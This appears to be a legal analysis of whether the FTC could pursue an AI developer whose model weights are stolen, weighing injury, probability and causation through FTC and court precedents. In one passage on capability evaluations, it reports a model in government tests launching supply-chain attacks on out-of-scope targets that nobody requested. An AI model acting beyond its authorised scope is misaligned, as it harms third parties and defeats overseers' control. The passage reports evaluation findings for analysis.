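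Victims might get nothing back, however. The order against Orkin only made it stop overcharging and reverse the increases. According to the Justice Department's Supreme Court brief, *Orkin Exterminating Company, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1988), the FTC would have needed a separate lawsuit to recover the $7 million, and would have had to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Carelessness about security would probably not meet that standard.

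### Deaths and dangers to health

Any court would call 10,000 deaths a substantial injury. The FTC has treated much smaller physical dangers as substantial injuries, including the tractor fuel that could burn a farmer and the free razor blades that a toddler might pick up. Ramirez noted that the FTC acted on the razor blades before any child had been hurt.

The developer would do better to argue that the danger is speculative. By this it could mean that the attack is improbable. At 0.03% a year it is, and the next part of the test deals with how much probability the law requires. The developer could also mean that there is no good reason to think a stolen model would help an attacker kill people. International Harvester could not have made this second argument about its tractors, because farmers had already been burned. No publicly known attacker has used a stolen frontier model to kill anyone,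 so the FTC would need other evidence of what such a model can do.

In 1980 the FTC also wrote that its action "might not be appropriate" where another agency has primary jurisdiction over a health or safety matter. Health and defence agencies already lead the government's work against biological attacks. The deaths would be no less serious an injury, but a developer could reasonably argue that the FTC should leave the subject alone.

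### LabMD and harm without a financial loss

The strategic loss costs no identifiable person money and physically injures no one. The closest argument in earlier cases is the FTC's claim, made about privacy, that exposing information can be a substantial injury even if no one misuses it.

LabMD was a laboratory that tested patients' samples for their doctors. In about 2005, someone installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and other files, on its billing manager's computer. The program made her entire documents folder available to other users. Most of the 950 or so files in it were music or videos, but one was a 1,718-page billing report on about 9,300 people. It contained their names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and codes for their medical tests, including tests for HIV, herpes and prostate cancer. Between two and five million people were on the file-sharing network at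 any time, and for about eleven months any of them could download the report.

Tiversa, a security company, was the only outsider known to have downloaded the report. It then tried to sell LabMD its services, and it falsely claimed that the report had spread further across the network. Tiversa gave a copy to a Dartmouth professor for his research, and an affiliate gave one to the FTC. LabMD never told the people in the report what had happened, so nobody knew whether any of them had suffered identity theft.

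In 2015, the FTC's administrative judge, Michael Chappell, dismissed an unfairness case the agency had brought in 2013. He reasoned that any harm from disclosure alone was "subjective or emotional" and that the FTC had not proved any tangible injury to go with it.

The commissioners reversed him in July 2016. Writing for them, Ramirez concluded that exposing sensitive medical information was a substantial injury "in and of itself". An expert had testified that revealing even that a patient had a medical test permanently breached the patient's privacy and could embarrass them or damage their reputation. Ramirez also cited federal and state laws that protect medical records, and the long-standing right to sue someone who publicises intimate facts. She used these laws to support the finding of injury but denied that breaking them would itself make a practice unfair.

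She had some precedent for counting harms of this kind. In 1985 the federal appeals court in Washington approved an FTC rule on consumer credit that rested partly on the humiliation some debt-collection methods caused. The judges found those injuries neither trivial nor speculative. But the debtors also risked losing property or their standing with an employer. In *Orkin*, the FTC had also counted customers' loss of certainty about their fees as an "intangible loss," but all of those customers faced higher bills too.

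In November 2016, the Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order against LabMD during the company's appeal. The court wrote that it was "not clear" that a reasonable reading of the statute covered intangible harms like these, according to WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Grants Stay of FTC Order Against LabMD* (2016). It relied on the Senate committee's statement that emotional and other subjective harms alone were not meant to suffice, and on the 1980 warning against speculative harms. It also doubted the FTC's reading of "likely". But LabMD needed only a serious argument to win the suspension, so the court did not finally decide either point.

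In June 2018 a different panel threw out the order. Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, held that it was too vague to enforce because it told LabMD to run a reasonable security program without identifying what the company had to stop doing. He assumed for the sake of argument that the FTC was right about the injury. The commissioners' view of privacy harm therefore still stands, though no appeals court has approved it.

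Even a complete FTC victory in *LabMD* would have set a narrow precedent. The 9,300 patients had a claim because the report was about them. A theft of weights would resemble *LabMD* only if the thief could extract personal information, such as a patient's records, that the model had memorised from its training data.

### Kochava and harm by later users

A case against Kochava, a company that sells location data from mobile phones, is closer to a theft of weights in that the harm the FTC feared depended on what strangers would do with the company's data. The agency sued in August 2022, alleging that buyers could follow a phone to an abortion clinic, a place of worship or a shelter, and then back to its owner's home.

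Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the federal trial court in Idaho dismissed the complaint in May 2023 but let the FTC amend it. The agency had offered two theories of injury. Under the first, buyers might use the data to stalk people, discriminate against them or expose them. Winmill accepted that such harms could count as substantial injuries, but the FTC had alleged only that they were possible. He held that it needed to allege that Kochava's sales created a "significant risk" of them, using the phrase from the 1980 footnote.

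The second theory was that selling the data invaded people's privacy whether or not anyone misused it. Winmill also accepted this in principle, taking a broader view of intangible harm than the Eleventh Circuit had in suspending the *LabMD* order. But he found the invasion the FTC described was not severe enough, because the data revealed sensitive facts only by inference, much of it could in principle come from lawful observation, and the FTC had not indicated how many people were affected.

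The FTC rewrote its complaint to allege that Kochava could also supply names, home addresses, email addresses and details such as ethnicity and political affiliation, which made it much easier to link a location history to a person. The new complaint also alleged that people had actually been targeted with location data from brokers. In February 2024 Winmill refused to dismiss it. When deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge takes the FTC's factual claims as true, so neither ruling establishes that anybody was harmed.

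A complaint about stolen weights that only listed terrible things a thief could do with the model would resemble the version that failed. To do better, the FTC would have to say who would use the model, for what, and why this was a serious risk. It could describe the fraud losses in that kind of detail. Calling the theft an invasion of everybody's security would not help, because Winmill looked for facts about particular people even when he accepted that an injury could be intangible.

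### What kind of injury is the strategic loss

The strategic loss falls on the United States and not on consumers, so the FTC's best chance is to describe it as an injury to each American. Whether that injury would be substantial depends on whether it is concrete, intangible or speculative, and there are arguments for each.

The harm is arguably concrete because a rival state either has the weights or doesn't, and once it copies them it has a capability that would otherwise have taken a great deal of money and time to develop. Analysts could estimate how many months of research the state had saved. But that estimate would measure the rival's gain, and perhaps the developer's loss, rather than any loss to American households, and a foreign state's gain does not automatically cause them an equal loss.

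The FTC might do better to compare the loss with the privacy harm in *LabMD*. On that view, the injury is complete and irreversible as soon as the weights are stolen, even if the thief never uses them. Americans then live in a less secure country, which changes their circumstances and not just how they feel. Ramirez argued that nothing in the statute excludes an "intangible but very real harm".

But she could point to a large body of law that gives each patient an interest in keeping medical records private, whereas no comparable law gives an individual citizen an interest in the country's lead over a rival in AI. That difference could defeat the claim in the Eleventh Circuit. Tjoflat wrote that a practice that causes substantial injury is still not unfair unless a well-established policy in a statute, the Constitution or court-made law condemns it. He traced LabMD's possible wrong to the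 law of negligence, which protects particular people from particular invasions of their interests. A claim based on shared national insecurity would also have to overcome the same court's doubts about intangible harm in general.

The strategic loss is arguably speculative because nothing has yet happened to any person, even though it is the most probable of the three harms and follows at once from the theft. The rival state would have to use the model, for example to speed up weapons research or undercut American companies, and the effects would then have to reach people's lives. Newer models might overtake the stolen one first, or the state might already have had something nearly as good. The FTC can describe the fraud it fears, down to the $100 that each victim loses, but it has no similar description of the strategic loss to which a court could assign a probability or an amount.

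This last argument seems the strongest. The loss to the country may be immediate, but the injury to individuals is speculative until the FTC can specify it. If the agency showed that the rival would probably use the stolen model to attack American hospitals and shut down their emergency rooms, that would be a concrete danger to patients. The FTC could then rely on it as a health and safety risk without mentioning the balance of power.

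### What a thief could do with the model

The fraud losses and the mass-casualty risk could also be challenged as speculative, because both depend on a stolen model being useful to criminals. By 2026, tests had provided direct evidence of what frontier models can do with their safeguards off. Such tests are particularly relevant to theft because the safeguards would do little to stop someone who had stolen the model.

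Some of the best evidence concerns hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether advanced models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the test could not show whether the model would succeed against a company watching for intruders.

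In September the institute reported on its tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people later install. The targets were outside the scope of the exercise, and nobody had asked for the attack. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports a rate of 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

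Given these results, a criminal with such a model could plausibly break into some poorly defended businesses, and might do damage he hadn't intended. But the results come from simulations, and the institute did not measure how much money a gang could take from households. In the hypothetical theft, the losses come from fraud, and much fraud works by persuading people to hand over money, which requires no break-in. The FTC would need separate evidence that the stolen model made such fraud more common or more profitable, especially if criminals could download another model that was nearly as good.

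The developer's own words might be the most awkward evidence about weapons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 safety report, warned that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". After writing this, a company would struggle to argue in court that the danger from a stolen copy was speculative. But Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

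The statement also includes the qualifier "well-resourced," which describes the foreign state that steals the weights much better than it describes most of the criminals who might get them later. In the example, the attack happens only after the criminals have the model. Greater capability also doesn't show that anyone intends to attack. The statement supports the claim that a stolen model could make a dangerous group more dangerous, but it can't justify the example's assumed 1% chance of an attack.

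The developer's best evidence is a trial with beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Together, the tasks resembled the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic material. The main outcome was whether participants completed the core steps, and there was no significant difference between the groups. Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed them, against 6.6% of those without, or about four people against five.

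A developer could fairly cite this result as evidence that access to a capable model does not turn an untrained person into a bioweapons maker. But there were so few successes in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and a thief in late 2026 would be after considerably stronger ones. No known laboratory trial of this kind has used 2026 models. A thief might also sell the weights to trained biologists, and a trial on novices is very weak evidence of how much a model would help them.

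The FTC could obtain better evidence in an actual case, because the developer would still have the original weights. An expert could remove the safeguards from a copy in a secure facility and test it on the tasks that the alleged fraud or attack would require. The results might help either side, but they would concern the stolen model rather than its predecessors.

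## How probable the injury must be

If the FTC sues before people have lost money or been hurt, it has to prove that the developer's weak security "is likely to cause" the injury. Congress did not say how likely the injury must be, or over what period. Expert tests could show what a stolen model can do, but not how likely anyone is to steal it and use it to harm the public.

On the stricter reading, an injury is likely only if it is probable, which lawyers usually take to mean more likely than not. On the looser reading, a significant risk is enough, and the FTC weighs the risk's probability and severity together, so a grave injury can qualify at a lower probability than a minor one. The choice of reading matters a great deal in the hypothetical theft because neither injury is probable. In any one year before the weights are stolen, the chance of the fraud losses is 3% and the chance of the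 attack is 0.03%.

### Two readings of one word

In the LabMD case, the FTC's judge and its commissioners disagreed about what "likely" means. Judge Chappell relied mainly on the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which gives the word's primary meaning as "having a high probability of occurring or being true". He found that the FTC's lawyers had proved, at most, that harm was possible.

When the commissioners reversed him, Ramirez (2016) cited other dictionaries in *Opinion of the Commission*. Black's Law Dictionary defines "likely", as used in "likely to show", as "showing a strong tendency" or "reasonably expected". In Collins, the word can mean "tending to or inclined" when it comes before a verb. She concluded that no dictionary settles the question.

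The Collins sense of "likely" is common in everyday speech. People say that drunk driving is likely to cause accidents, although most drunk drivers get home without one. They mean that it causes accidents when enough people do it. This sense fits the theft of model weights less well, because only a few companies build frontier models and thefts would be rare, whereas drunk driving recurs over thousands of trips.

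Chappell also inferred that Congress had rejected a looser standard, because it wrote "likely to cause" instead of using the phrase "significant risk of concrete harm" from the FTC's 1980 statement. Ramirez found no sign of this in the legislative history, and pointed out that Congress had approved the statement's discussion of substantial injury. Chappell's inference has some force, since Congress took most of the test from the 1980 statement and could have taken these words too. But Congress may have just wanted to say the same thing more briefly.

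Ramirez held that a significant risk of injury satisfies the statute, and that a practice can be unfair even if the injury is unlikely, provided the injury is large enough. She rejected the still higher standard LabMD proposed, which came from the rules on who may sue in federal court. She reasoned that those rules limit private disputes, while Congress meant the FTC to act before harm occurs.

She also cited *Wyndham*, the case about hotel guests' card details, in which the Third Circuit Court of Appeals described the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis that considers "the probability and expected size" of harms. But the court was describing the whole test, including the step at which a judge weighs harm against benefits. Severity counts at that step, but it doesn't follow that severity also lowers the bar for calling an injury likely.

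The commissioners' decision was narrower than their reasoning. They found that leaving this one report open to millions of strangers was likely to cause substantial injury. The FTC's lawyers had also argued that LabMD's poor security endangered all 750,000 patients whose records it held, regardless of the file-sharing program. In 2010, an outside firm had found urgent and critical weaknesses on four of the seven LabMD servers it tested. The commissioners declined to rule on this broader argument because they could decide the case without it. The FTC would need a very similar argument against a developer that has left a weakness open but has not yet lost its weights.

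### The Eleventh Circuit's doubts

The Eleventh Circuit's judges suspended the FTC's order in 2016, writing that the agency could not reasonably equate "likely to cause" with "significant risk". According to WilmerHale, they did not read "likely" to cover "something that has a low likelihood".

The judges did not adopt Chappell's reading either. According to *US appeals court narrows FTC's unfair standard in LabMD case*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they accepted that an injury need not be highly probable but gave no further guidance. They would presumably have found a 3% chance too low and a 60% chance high enough, but it is hard to guess how they would have treated a 30% chance.

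The ruling is weak authority, mainly because LabMD needed to show little to get it. A company seeking a stay can succeed with a less certain legal argument if the other considerations strongly favour it, and here they did. According to a summary by Midpage, a legal research service, LabMD had stopped operating, had almost no assets, and could not have recovered its compliance costs from the government if it later won. The FTC had already denied the same request, but the commissioners accepted in the *Order Denying Respondent LabMD, Inc.’s Application for Stay of Final Order* that how strong a company's legal argument must be depends on the other factors.

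The order is published in the Federal Appendix, which collects appeals court decisions not designated as precedent. Under the Eleventh Circuit's rules, a ruling on a motion also doesn't bind the judges who later hear the appeal. Those judges did not decide the question, because in 2018 they threw out the FTC's order for vagueness.

A developer's lawyers would still quote the stay order, partly because its language is unusually strong, according to Bloomberg Law's *Would an Appeals Court Ruling for LabMD Portend a Sea Change*. The judges also doubted that the FTC's reading was reasonable, which was all it had to be before *Loper Bright*. The FTC would now have to persuade a judge that its reading is the best one.

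### The tractors that sprayed burning fuel

Ramirez's leading precedent for acting on a small risk was International Harvester, which she called "the quintessential unfairness case", according to WilmerHale's *LabMD Opinion Reverses ALJ Decision*. She took it to show that a company can act unfairly by failing to warn of a risk below 0.001% if the result may be death or disfigurement.

The FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) involved some 1.3 million gasoline tractors the company had built since 1939. The fuel tank sat just above and behind the engine, where engine heat and hot air from the radiator could boil the gasoline, which starts to boil at about 95°F. If the fuel gave off vapour faster than the tank could vent it, pressure built up and held back further boiling while the fuel kept getting hotter. When a driver then loosened the cap, the pressure dropped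 and some of the fuel boiled all at once, shooting out of the tank in what engineers called a fuel geyser.

In one company test, the geyser rose twenty feet and the tank lost seven gallons. A spark from the generator or heat from the exhaust could ignite the fuel. One farmer testified that by the time he reached for the switch to stop his engine, he was "one ball of fire". Drivers had ordinary reasons to open the cap, because some older tractors had no fuel gauge and excess pressure could make an engine sputter as if it were running out of fuel.

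Harvester began receiving reports of geysers in 1955 and learned of the first injury in 1957. The following year it warned its dealers, who generally did not pass such bulletins on to customers. In 1963, after injured farmers had begun to sue, it told buyers of new tractors not to open the cap while the engine was running or hot, but the warning didn't mention geysers and didn't go to owners of older tractors. In August 1980 the company finally wrote to some 630,000 customers, described the danger plainly and offered them a free cap that prevented it.

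By then the FTC had evidence of more than 90 geysers. Twelve had caused significant burns, and one of the twelve victims died. Harvester acknowledged two more deaths in fuel fires that might have started the same way. The FTC issued no order, because Harvester had finally given an adequate warning and no longer made gasoline tractors.

Twelve injuries among 1.3 million tractors over more than forty years is about one for every 108,000 tractors. The FTC rejected the deception charge because that rate was so low, but it based its finding of unfairness on the burns that geysers had already caused. Commissioner Douglas wrote in the opinion that unfairness cases "usually involve actual and completed harms". He added in a footnote that the FTC could also act on likely injury, though it usually did not.

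Harvester therefore shows that a low accident rate is no defence once people have been hurt, but it is much weaker support for liability based on a predicted injury. The FTC would have created the precedent it needs against an AI developer if it had sued in 1956, after the first reports of geysers but before the first reported injury. The commissioners were also not interpreting the words "is likely to cause", which Congress enacted ten years after the decision.

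The 0.001% figure is also easy to misuse because it measures the risk to each tractor. With so many tractors in use, geysers injured someone every three or four years on average, and further injuries were close to certain. The 0.03% in the hypothetical theft is the chance that the attack happens at all in a given year, so in nearly every year nobody would die.

The two figures are easier to compare as yearly risks per person and per tractor. If all 10,000 victims of the attack were Americans, each American would face roughly a one in 110 million chance of dying in it each year. For each tractor, the yearly chance of a burn injury was at least one in 4.3 million. So the attack is the rarer danger on this measure too, though it is far deadlier when it happens. A developer could reasonably argue that Harvester covers harms that are rare for each person but bound to happen to somebody, not a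 harm that will probably never happen.

Older FTC cases give little guidance. The commissioners mentioned one about a toy that could break and injure a child's eye, but three children had already been hurt. They also mentioned an order against Uncle Ben's, the rice company, over television advertisements that showed a child cooking without an adult. That case did involve predicted harm, because the FTC feared that other children would copy what they saw. But Uncle Ben's settled, as Philip Morris had over its razor blades, so neither company tested the theory in court.

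### D-Link and the risk that nobody measured

D-Link, which sells home routers and internet-connected cameras, did test it. The FTC sued the company over the devices' poor security without claiming that anyone had broken into one. Judge James Donato, of the federal trial court in Northern California, dismissed the unfairness claim on 19 September 2017. WilmerHale's *District Court Dismisses FTC’s “Unfairness” Claim Against Internet of Things Manufacturer* reports that he also dismissed two of the five misrepresentation counts and let the other three go ahead.

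According to JD Supra, a legal news site, Donato objected that the FTC had not alleged any loss of money or any incident in which an outsider reached sensitive data, and that saying D-Link had put consumers at "risk" was not enough. Inside Privacy's *District Court Dismisses Multiple Counts in FTC's Complaint Against D-Link* adds that he saw a "mere possibility of injury", in sharp contrast to other data-security complaints that had survived.

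A complaint against a developer before any theft would have the same weakness. The FTC could identify a gap in the company's defences, but not anyone who had exploited it. If Donato meant that the agency must always wait for an incident, his ruling is hard to reconcile with the statute, because "is likely to cause" would then add almost nothing to "causes". He may have meant only that the FTC had given him no facts from which to judge how likely an incident was. *Settlement in Federal Trade Commission v. D-Link Systems*, by Cause of Action Institute, which defended D-Link, quotes him on the "absence of any concrete facts".

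On that narrower view, the FTC could strengthen its case against a developer with evidence of how likely the injury was, such as evidence that foreign intruders had already tried to get in or that a hired tester had used the weakness to reach the weights. Judge Winmill took a similar approach in *Kochava*, the location-data case, when he required the FTC to allege facts showing a "significant risk". He and Donato are both trial judges, so neither ruling binds other courts.

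Donato left the FTC free to try again. Hogan Lovells' *Court trims FTC complaint asserting deception and unfairness claims* reports that he suggested the unfairness claim might have done better if the agency had tied it to D-Link's statements about its products. That would help people who paid for a secure device and got an insecure one. The same approach would protect an AI developer's customers who relied on its promises, but it would not help the victims of a later fraud. D-Link settled with no finding of liability, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

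### When the FTC sues

In the hypothetical theft, the chance of each harm rises sharply as events unfold. Before any theft, the yearly chance is 3% for the fraud losses and 0.03% for the attack. Once the FTC knows that a foreign state has copied the weights, the chances are 30% and 0.3%. Once it knows that criminals have the model, the fraud losses are certain and the attack has a 1% chance.

The FTC could also estimate a higher probability before the theft by considering a longer period. If each year carries the same independent 3% risk of the fraud losses, the chance that they happen at least once in ten years is about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The chance of the attack over ten years is about 0.3%.

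| When the FTC sues | Harm | Chance | Probable? | More than a low likelihood? | Significant risk, given its severity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any theft, looking one year ahead | Fraud losses | 3% | No | No | Probably |
| | Attack | 0.03% | No | No | Possibly |
| Before any theft, looking ten years ahead | Fraud losses | 26% | No | Unclear | Yes |
| | Attack | 0.3% | No | No | Possibly |
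| After a known theft | Fraud losses | 30% | No | Unclear | Yes |
| | Attack | 0.3% | No | No | Possibly |
| After a known leak to criminals | Fraud losses | Certain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Attack | 1% | No | No | Probably |

The second standard comes from the Eleventh Circuit's stay order, and the third is Ramirez's. The attack is not probable at any stage, so on Chappell's reading the FTC could not rely on it until it happened.

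Using a ten-year period would be open to challenge because it requires assuming that the developer leaves a known security hole open for a decade and that the model stays worth stealing throughout. Even on those assumptions, which favor the FTC, the fraud losses would take 23 years to become more likely than not. The FTC could reply that the statute sets no time limit and that the agency counted Harvester's accidents over four decades. But farmers were still driving old tractors in 1980, whereas criminals in 2046 are unlikely to want a model from 2026.

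The FTC would also have trouble relying on the increase after a theft. WilmerHale reports that the *LabMD* commissioners judged a practice by how likely it was to cause harm when it occurred, not by its outcome. This helped the FTC in that case, because LabMD could not escape liability merely because no patient had reported a loss. It would hurt the FTC here, because the developer's weak security had a 3% yearly chance of leading to the fraud losses on the day before the theft, and the theft does not change that earlier probability.

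The FTC could answer that in *LabMD* it started from a file already exposed and asked what was likely to follow. If it may likewise start from weights already stolen, the relevant chance of injury is 30%. The developer would object that LabMD's own employee had put the file where strangers could take it, whereas the foreign state had to break in. That objection is reasonable, though perhaps weaker if the developer knew about the security flaw.

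Once criminals have defrauded people, the FTC can argue that the practice "causes" injury, without having to predict it. The dispute would then be over whether the developer or the criminals caused the injury. The FTC's case would be strongest at this stage, but an order could do the least about the stolen copy. An order before the theft could prevent all three harms, but the FTC would have to defend it with a probability of injury of 3% or less. If the theft stayed hidden, the FTC might also miss the chance to act between the theft and the fraud.

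### How remote is too remote

Ramirez's reading is attractive for dangers like the attack. If a company could cheaply remove a one in 3,300 chance of 10,000 deaths, most people would want someone to make it do so. But she set no lower limit on probability, and without one, a sufficiently terrible outcome could make any practice "likely" to cause injury.

Suppose the developer repairs the weakness and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 0.1%. The chance of the attack falls to about one in 330,000, but the attack would still kill 10,000 people. If severity can make up for any shortfall in probability, even this careful developer counts as "likely" to cause substantial injury. The FTC would presumably clear it only when weighing the harm against the cost of still tighter security. That weighing alone would then decide the case, and a judge would ask why Congress included the word "likely".

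Multiplying probability by severity makes the problem worse, because it can rank a far-fetched danger above a more likely one. In the example as first described, the attack causes three expected deaths a year. A one in a billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth gives eight expected deaths, so it would count as more serious. Ramirez did not propose such a formula, and her phrase "significant risk" suggests that some risks are too small to count.

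The commissioners in *Harvester* came closer to setting a limit. A dissenting colleague objected that they relied too heavily on accident rates when the law was concerned with risk. The FTC replied that everyone is at risk of everything all the time in the conversational sense, and that this sense of risk is useless for deciding liability without some measure of probability. Accident rates were the best measure it had, but for a danger with no track record, it would look for the most convincing indirect evidence.

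That requirement would exclude catastrophes for which nobody can offer more than a hypothetical scenario. It would also help the FTC with the fraud losses, because police and banks have long experience of fraud and tests show some of what current models can do. The estimate for the attack would depend almost entirely on which expert made it. One might put the chance of an attack after a leak at 1%, as in the example, and another at 0.01%. The yearly chance of an attack, estimated before any theft, would then be one in 3,300 or one in 330,000, and a judge would have no record of such attacks to help choose between them.

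A court could instead set a minimum probability, say 1%. The fraud losses would meet it from the start, but the attack would meet it only after a leak to criminals. Neither the statute nor the 1980 statement supports 1% over 5% or 0.1%, though, and judges are usually reluctant to make up a number. They would more likely ask whether an ordinary person could reasonably call the injury likely. A 30% chance of fraud losses might pass that test, particularly with five million victims, but a 1-in-3,300 chance of an attack almost certainly would not, however many people might die.

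The FTC might try to avoid this difficulty by relying on the fraud losses alone to show a likely injury, and citing the deaths only as a further reason to condemn the practice. The statute's wording makes this awkward, because the injury that the FTC weighs against the benefits is the same one that the practice "causes or is likely to cause". If the deaths are too improbable to count as likely, the developer can argue that they shouldn't count in the balance either.

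## Whether the developer causes harm done by thieves and later users

The FTC must also connect the injury to the developer's own practice, but in the hypothetical theft, people other than the developer commit the fraud and killings.

Lawyers usually split causation into two parts. Factual cause exists if the injury would not have happened had the company behaved properly. Proximate cause requires a connection between the company's conduct and the injury that is close enough to make holding the company responsible fair. Someone else's crime makes proximate cause harder to show, because the criminal is plainly more to blame.

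### From the open weakness to the victim

The chain of events leading to fraud losses starts when the developer leaves a security weakness open. A foreign state decides to exploit it and copies the weights. Criminals then have to obtain the model, which they might buy or steal from the state or receive from a disloyal official. They decide to use it for fraud, perhaps by setting up fake shops or phoning grandparents in a cloned voice. Finally, the victims believe the criminals and pay them.

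Three decisions by people the developer doesn't control therefore come between its failure and the injury. Each would normally be a crime under US law, and each person could have decided otherwise. In the example, the model stays out of criminals' hands 70% of the time. If an official leaked the file accidentally by leaving it on an open server, the chain would include one fewer deliberate crime but the same number of steps. The victim also makes a choice, but does so innocently after being deceived.

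The attack that kills 10,000 people requires at least three crimes, or four if the attacker gets the model from the fraudsters. The strategic loss requires only the theft, so it has the shortest causal chain, but it is the only one of these harms that isn't a consumer injury.

### Wyndham and the stolen card numbers

The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) is the most useful ruling on a company that was itself the victim of a break-in. Wyndham licensed its brand to about 90 independently owned hotels and ran a network that connected their computers to its data centre. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let the hotels store card numbers in readable text. It also alleged that one hotel used "micros" as both the user name and password for remote access, and that another connected to the network with an operating system that had not received a security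 update in over three years.

In April 2008, hackers broke into a Phoenix hotel's network and guessed passwords until they reached an administrator's account. They took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to a domain in Russia. In March 2009, hackers took card details for about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham didn't notice for two months, until customers complained of fraudulent charges. A third intrusion late that year exposed about 69,000 people at 28 hotels. The FTC alleged that hackers obtained the card details of more than 619,000 people in total, and that fraud losses came to at least $10.6 million, or about $17 per person.

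Wyndham argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimise the business itself. Judge Thomas Ambro, writing for the court, could think of no authority for this. He held that a company generally remains liable for foreseeable harm even if its conduct was not the "most proximate cause". He cited the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law. Under its rule, if a person's conduct is careless partly because someone else is likely to act in a certain way, that act does not excuse the careless person, even when it is a crime.

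The ruling has limits as a precedent for stolen weights. Wyndham was asking the court to dismiss the case, so Ambro took the FTC's allegations as true, and he declined to decide whether the agency had properly pleaded the elements of unfairness. Wyndham also didn't argue that the intrusions were unforeseeable, a claim Ambro thought would be particularly implausible for the second and third. The company settled in December 2015, before any trial. The victims were hotel guests, and Ambro noted that Wyndham had attracted customers with a privacy policy, failed to honour it and kept the profits, whereas a developer has no such relationship with a bystander.

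### Neovi and the fraudulent checks

The victims in *Neovi* were strangers to the company. From 2000 to 2006, Neovi's website, Qchex.com, let users create checks and send them by post or email. A user needed only an email address and the details of a bank account, and for most of that time the bank account could be somebody else's. Neovi froze more than 13,750 user accounts for fraud. Those accounts had produced nearly 155,000 checks worth more than $402 million, over half the value of all checks drawn through the site. The victims included Goldman Sachs and the FTC.

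Neovi claimed that only its users created checks, because the software did nothing without their input. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc.*, McKeown (2010) replied that by this logic a publisher doesn't create books, because authors supply the words, and that other people's contributions "do not magically erase" the company's own. She held that a company can injure consumers by contributing to someone else's fraud if the injury was a "predictable consequence" of what it did, and that the FTC need not prove the company actually knew of the harm. She also drew on the trial ruling in *Accusearch*, which found that Accusearch caused others to lie and cheat each time it ordered phone records.

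A developer whose weights were stolen would say that Neovi did far more to cause harm than the developer did. Neovi's system created the checks and made them look genuine, and a related company's staff printed and mailed many of them. Neovi had received thousands of complaints, and its president testified that he had expected fraudulent use from the start. McKeown stressed that Neovi was liable for "its own deeds", and she took no position on whether merely aiding a fraud would violate the FTC Act. A developer whose weights are stolen produces nothing for the fraudsters and may not know that those fraudsters exist.

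### What a weight theft adds

| | *Neovi* | *Wyndham* | Fraud losses after a weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's conduct | Created checks without proper verification | Protected card data poorly | Left a known weakness open |
| Crimes that followed | A fraudster ordered a check on someone else's account | Hackers took card numbers, and they or others charged the cards | A state copies the weights, someone passes on or steals the copy, and criminals defraud people |
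| Number of crimes | One | Two | Three, or two if the leak is accidental |
| Company's role after the first crime | Made and delivered the check | None | None |
| Victims | Account holders with no dealings with Neovi | Hotel guests | Mostly bystanders |

A weight theft usually involves one more crime than the chain in *Wyndham* and two more than the chain in *Neovi*. The number of crimes matters less than how they are related. A stolen card number has little use except to charge the card, so in *Wyndham* the fraud was probably the reason for the break-in. A foreign state has many reasons to want a frontier model besides defrauding American households. The fraud results from a later decision by other people with other motives.

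The FTC would also have to combine the two precedents. In *Wyndham*, the company's fault was weak security, but the victims were guests at its hotels. The victims in *Neovi* were strangers to the company, but it took an active part in causing the harm. A court that accepted both rulings could still hesitate to apply them together to a company that took no active part and had no connection with the victims.

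### Whether the crimes were foreseeable

A developer that knew of the weakness could hardly claim that the theft was unforeseeable, particularly after Anthropic delayed training a model to strengthen its protection against such theft.

Criminal misuse is also easy to foresee. A company that pays engineers to stop criminals from misusing its model through the official service can foresee criminals misusing a stolen copy. Under the Restatement's rule, that misuse would then be one of the hazards that make weak security careless. This reasoning could cover even the mass-casualty attack if the developer's safety reports discussed that danger, though an attack can be foreseeable without being likely.

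The transfer from the state to criminals is the most doubtful step, because a government that stole a strategic asset would presumably guard it. But governments do sometimes lose control of such assets. The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Within a month, the WannaCry attack had used it to lock computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. One episode can't justify the example's 30%, but it suggests that a leak isn't far-fetched.

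The FTC might not have to show that the developer could have foreseen exactly how the stolen weights would lead to harm. Ambro quoted a 1995 ruling by another appeals court that a company can be responsible for harm involving someone else's crime if the company made the crime easier and both the crime and "some ultimate harm" were reasonably foreseeable. A judge who followed that approach could count the fraud losses as harm the developer caused without deciding whether it should have predicted a sale, a leak or a second theft.

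### A state that would have got in anyway

Even if the crimes were foreseeable, the developer could argue that fixing the weakness would have made no difference, because the most capable intelligence services can bribe employees, tamper with hardware or find flaws that nobody else knows about. This argument would have been weak for Wyndham, because an attacker didn't need a state's resources to guess the password "micros".

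The strength of the defence depends on how much risk the repair would have removed. In the example, the chance of theft is 10% in each year the weakness stays open. If the state would still have a 4% chance after a repair, about six of every ten thefts would be due to the weakness, and the other four would have happened anyway. The FTC could then say that any particular theft was more likely than not the result of the developer's failure. If the repair would only have cut the chance to 8%, the weakness would account for just two thefts in ten. On these figures alone the FTC would then fail, because the repair must remove more than half the risk for the weakness to be the more likely cause.

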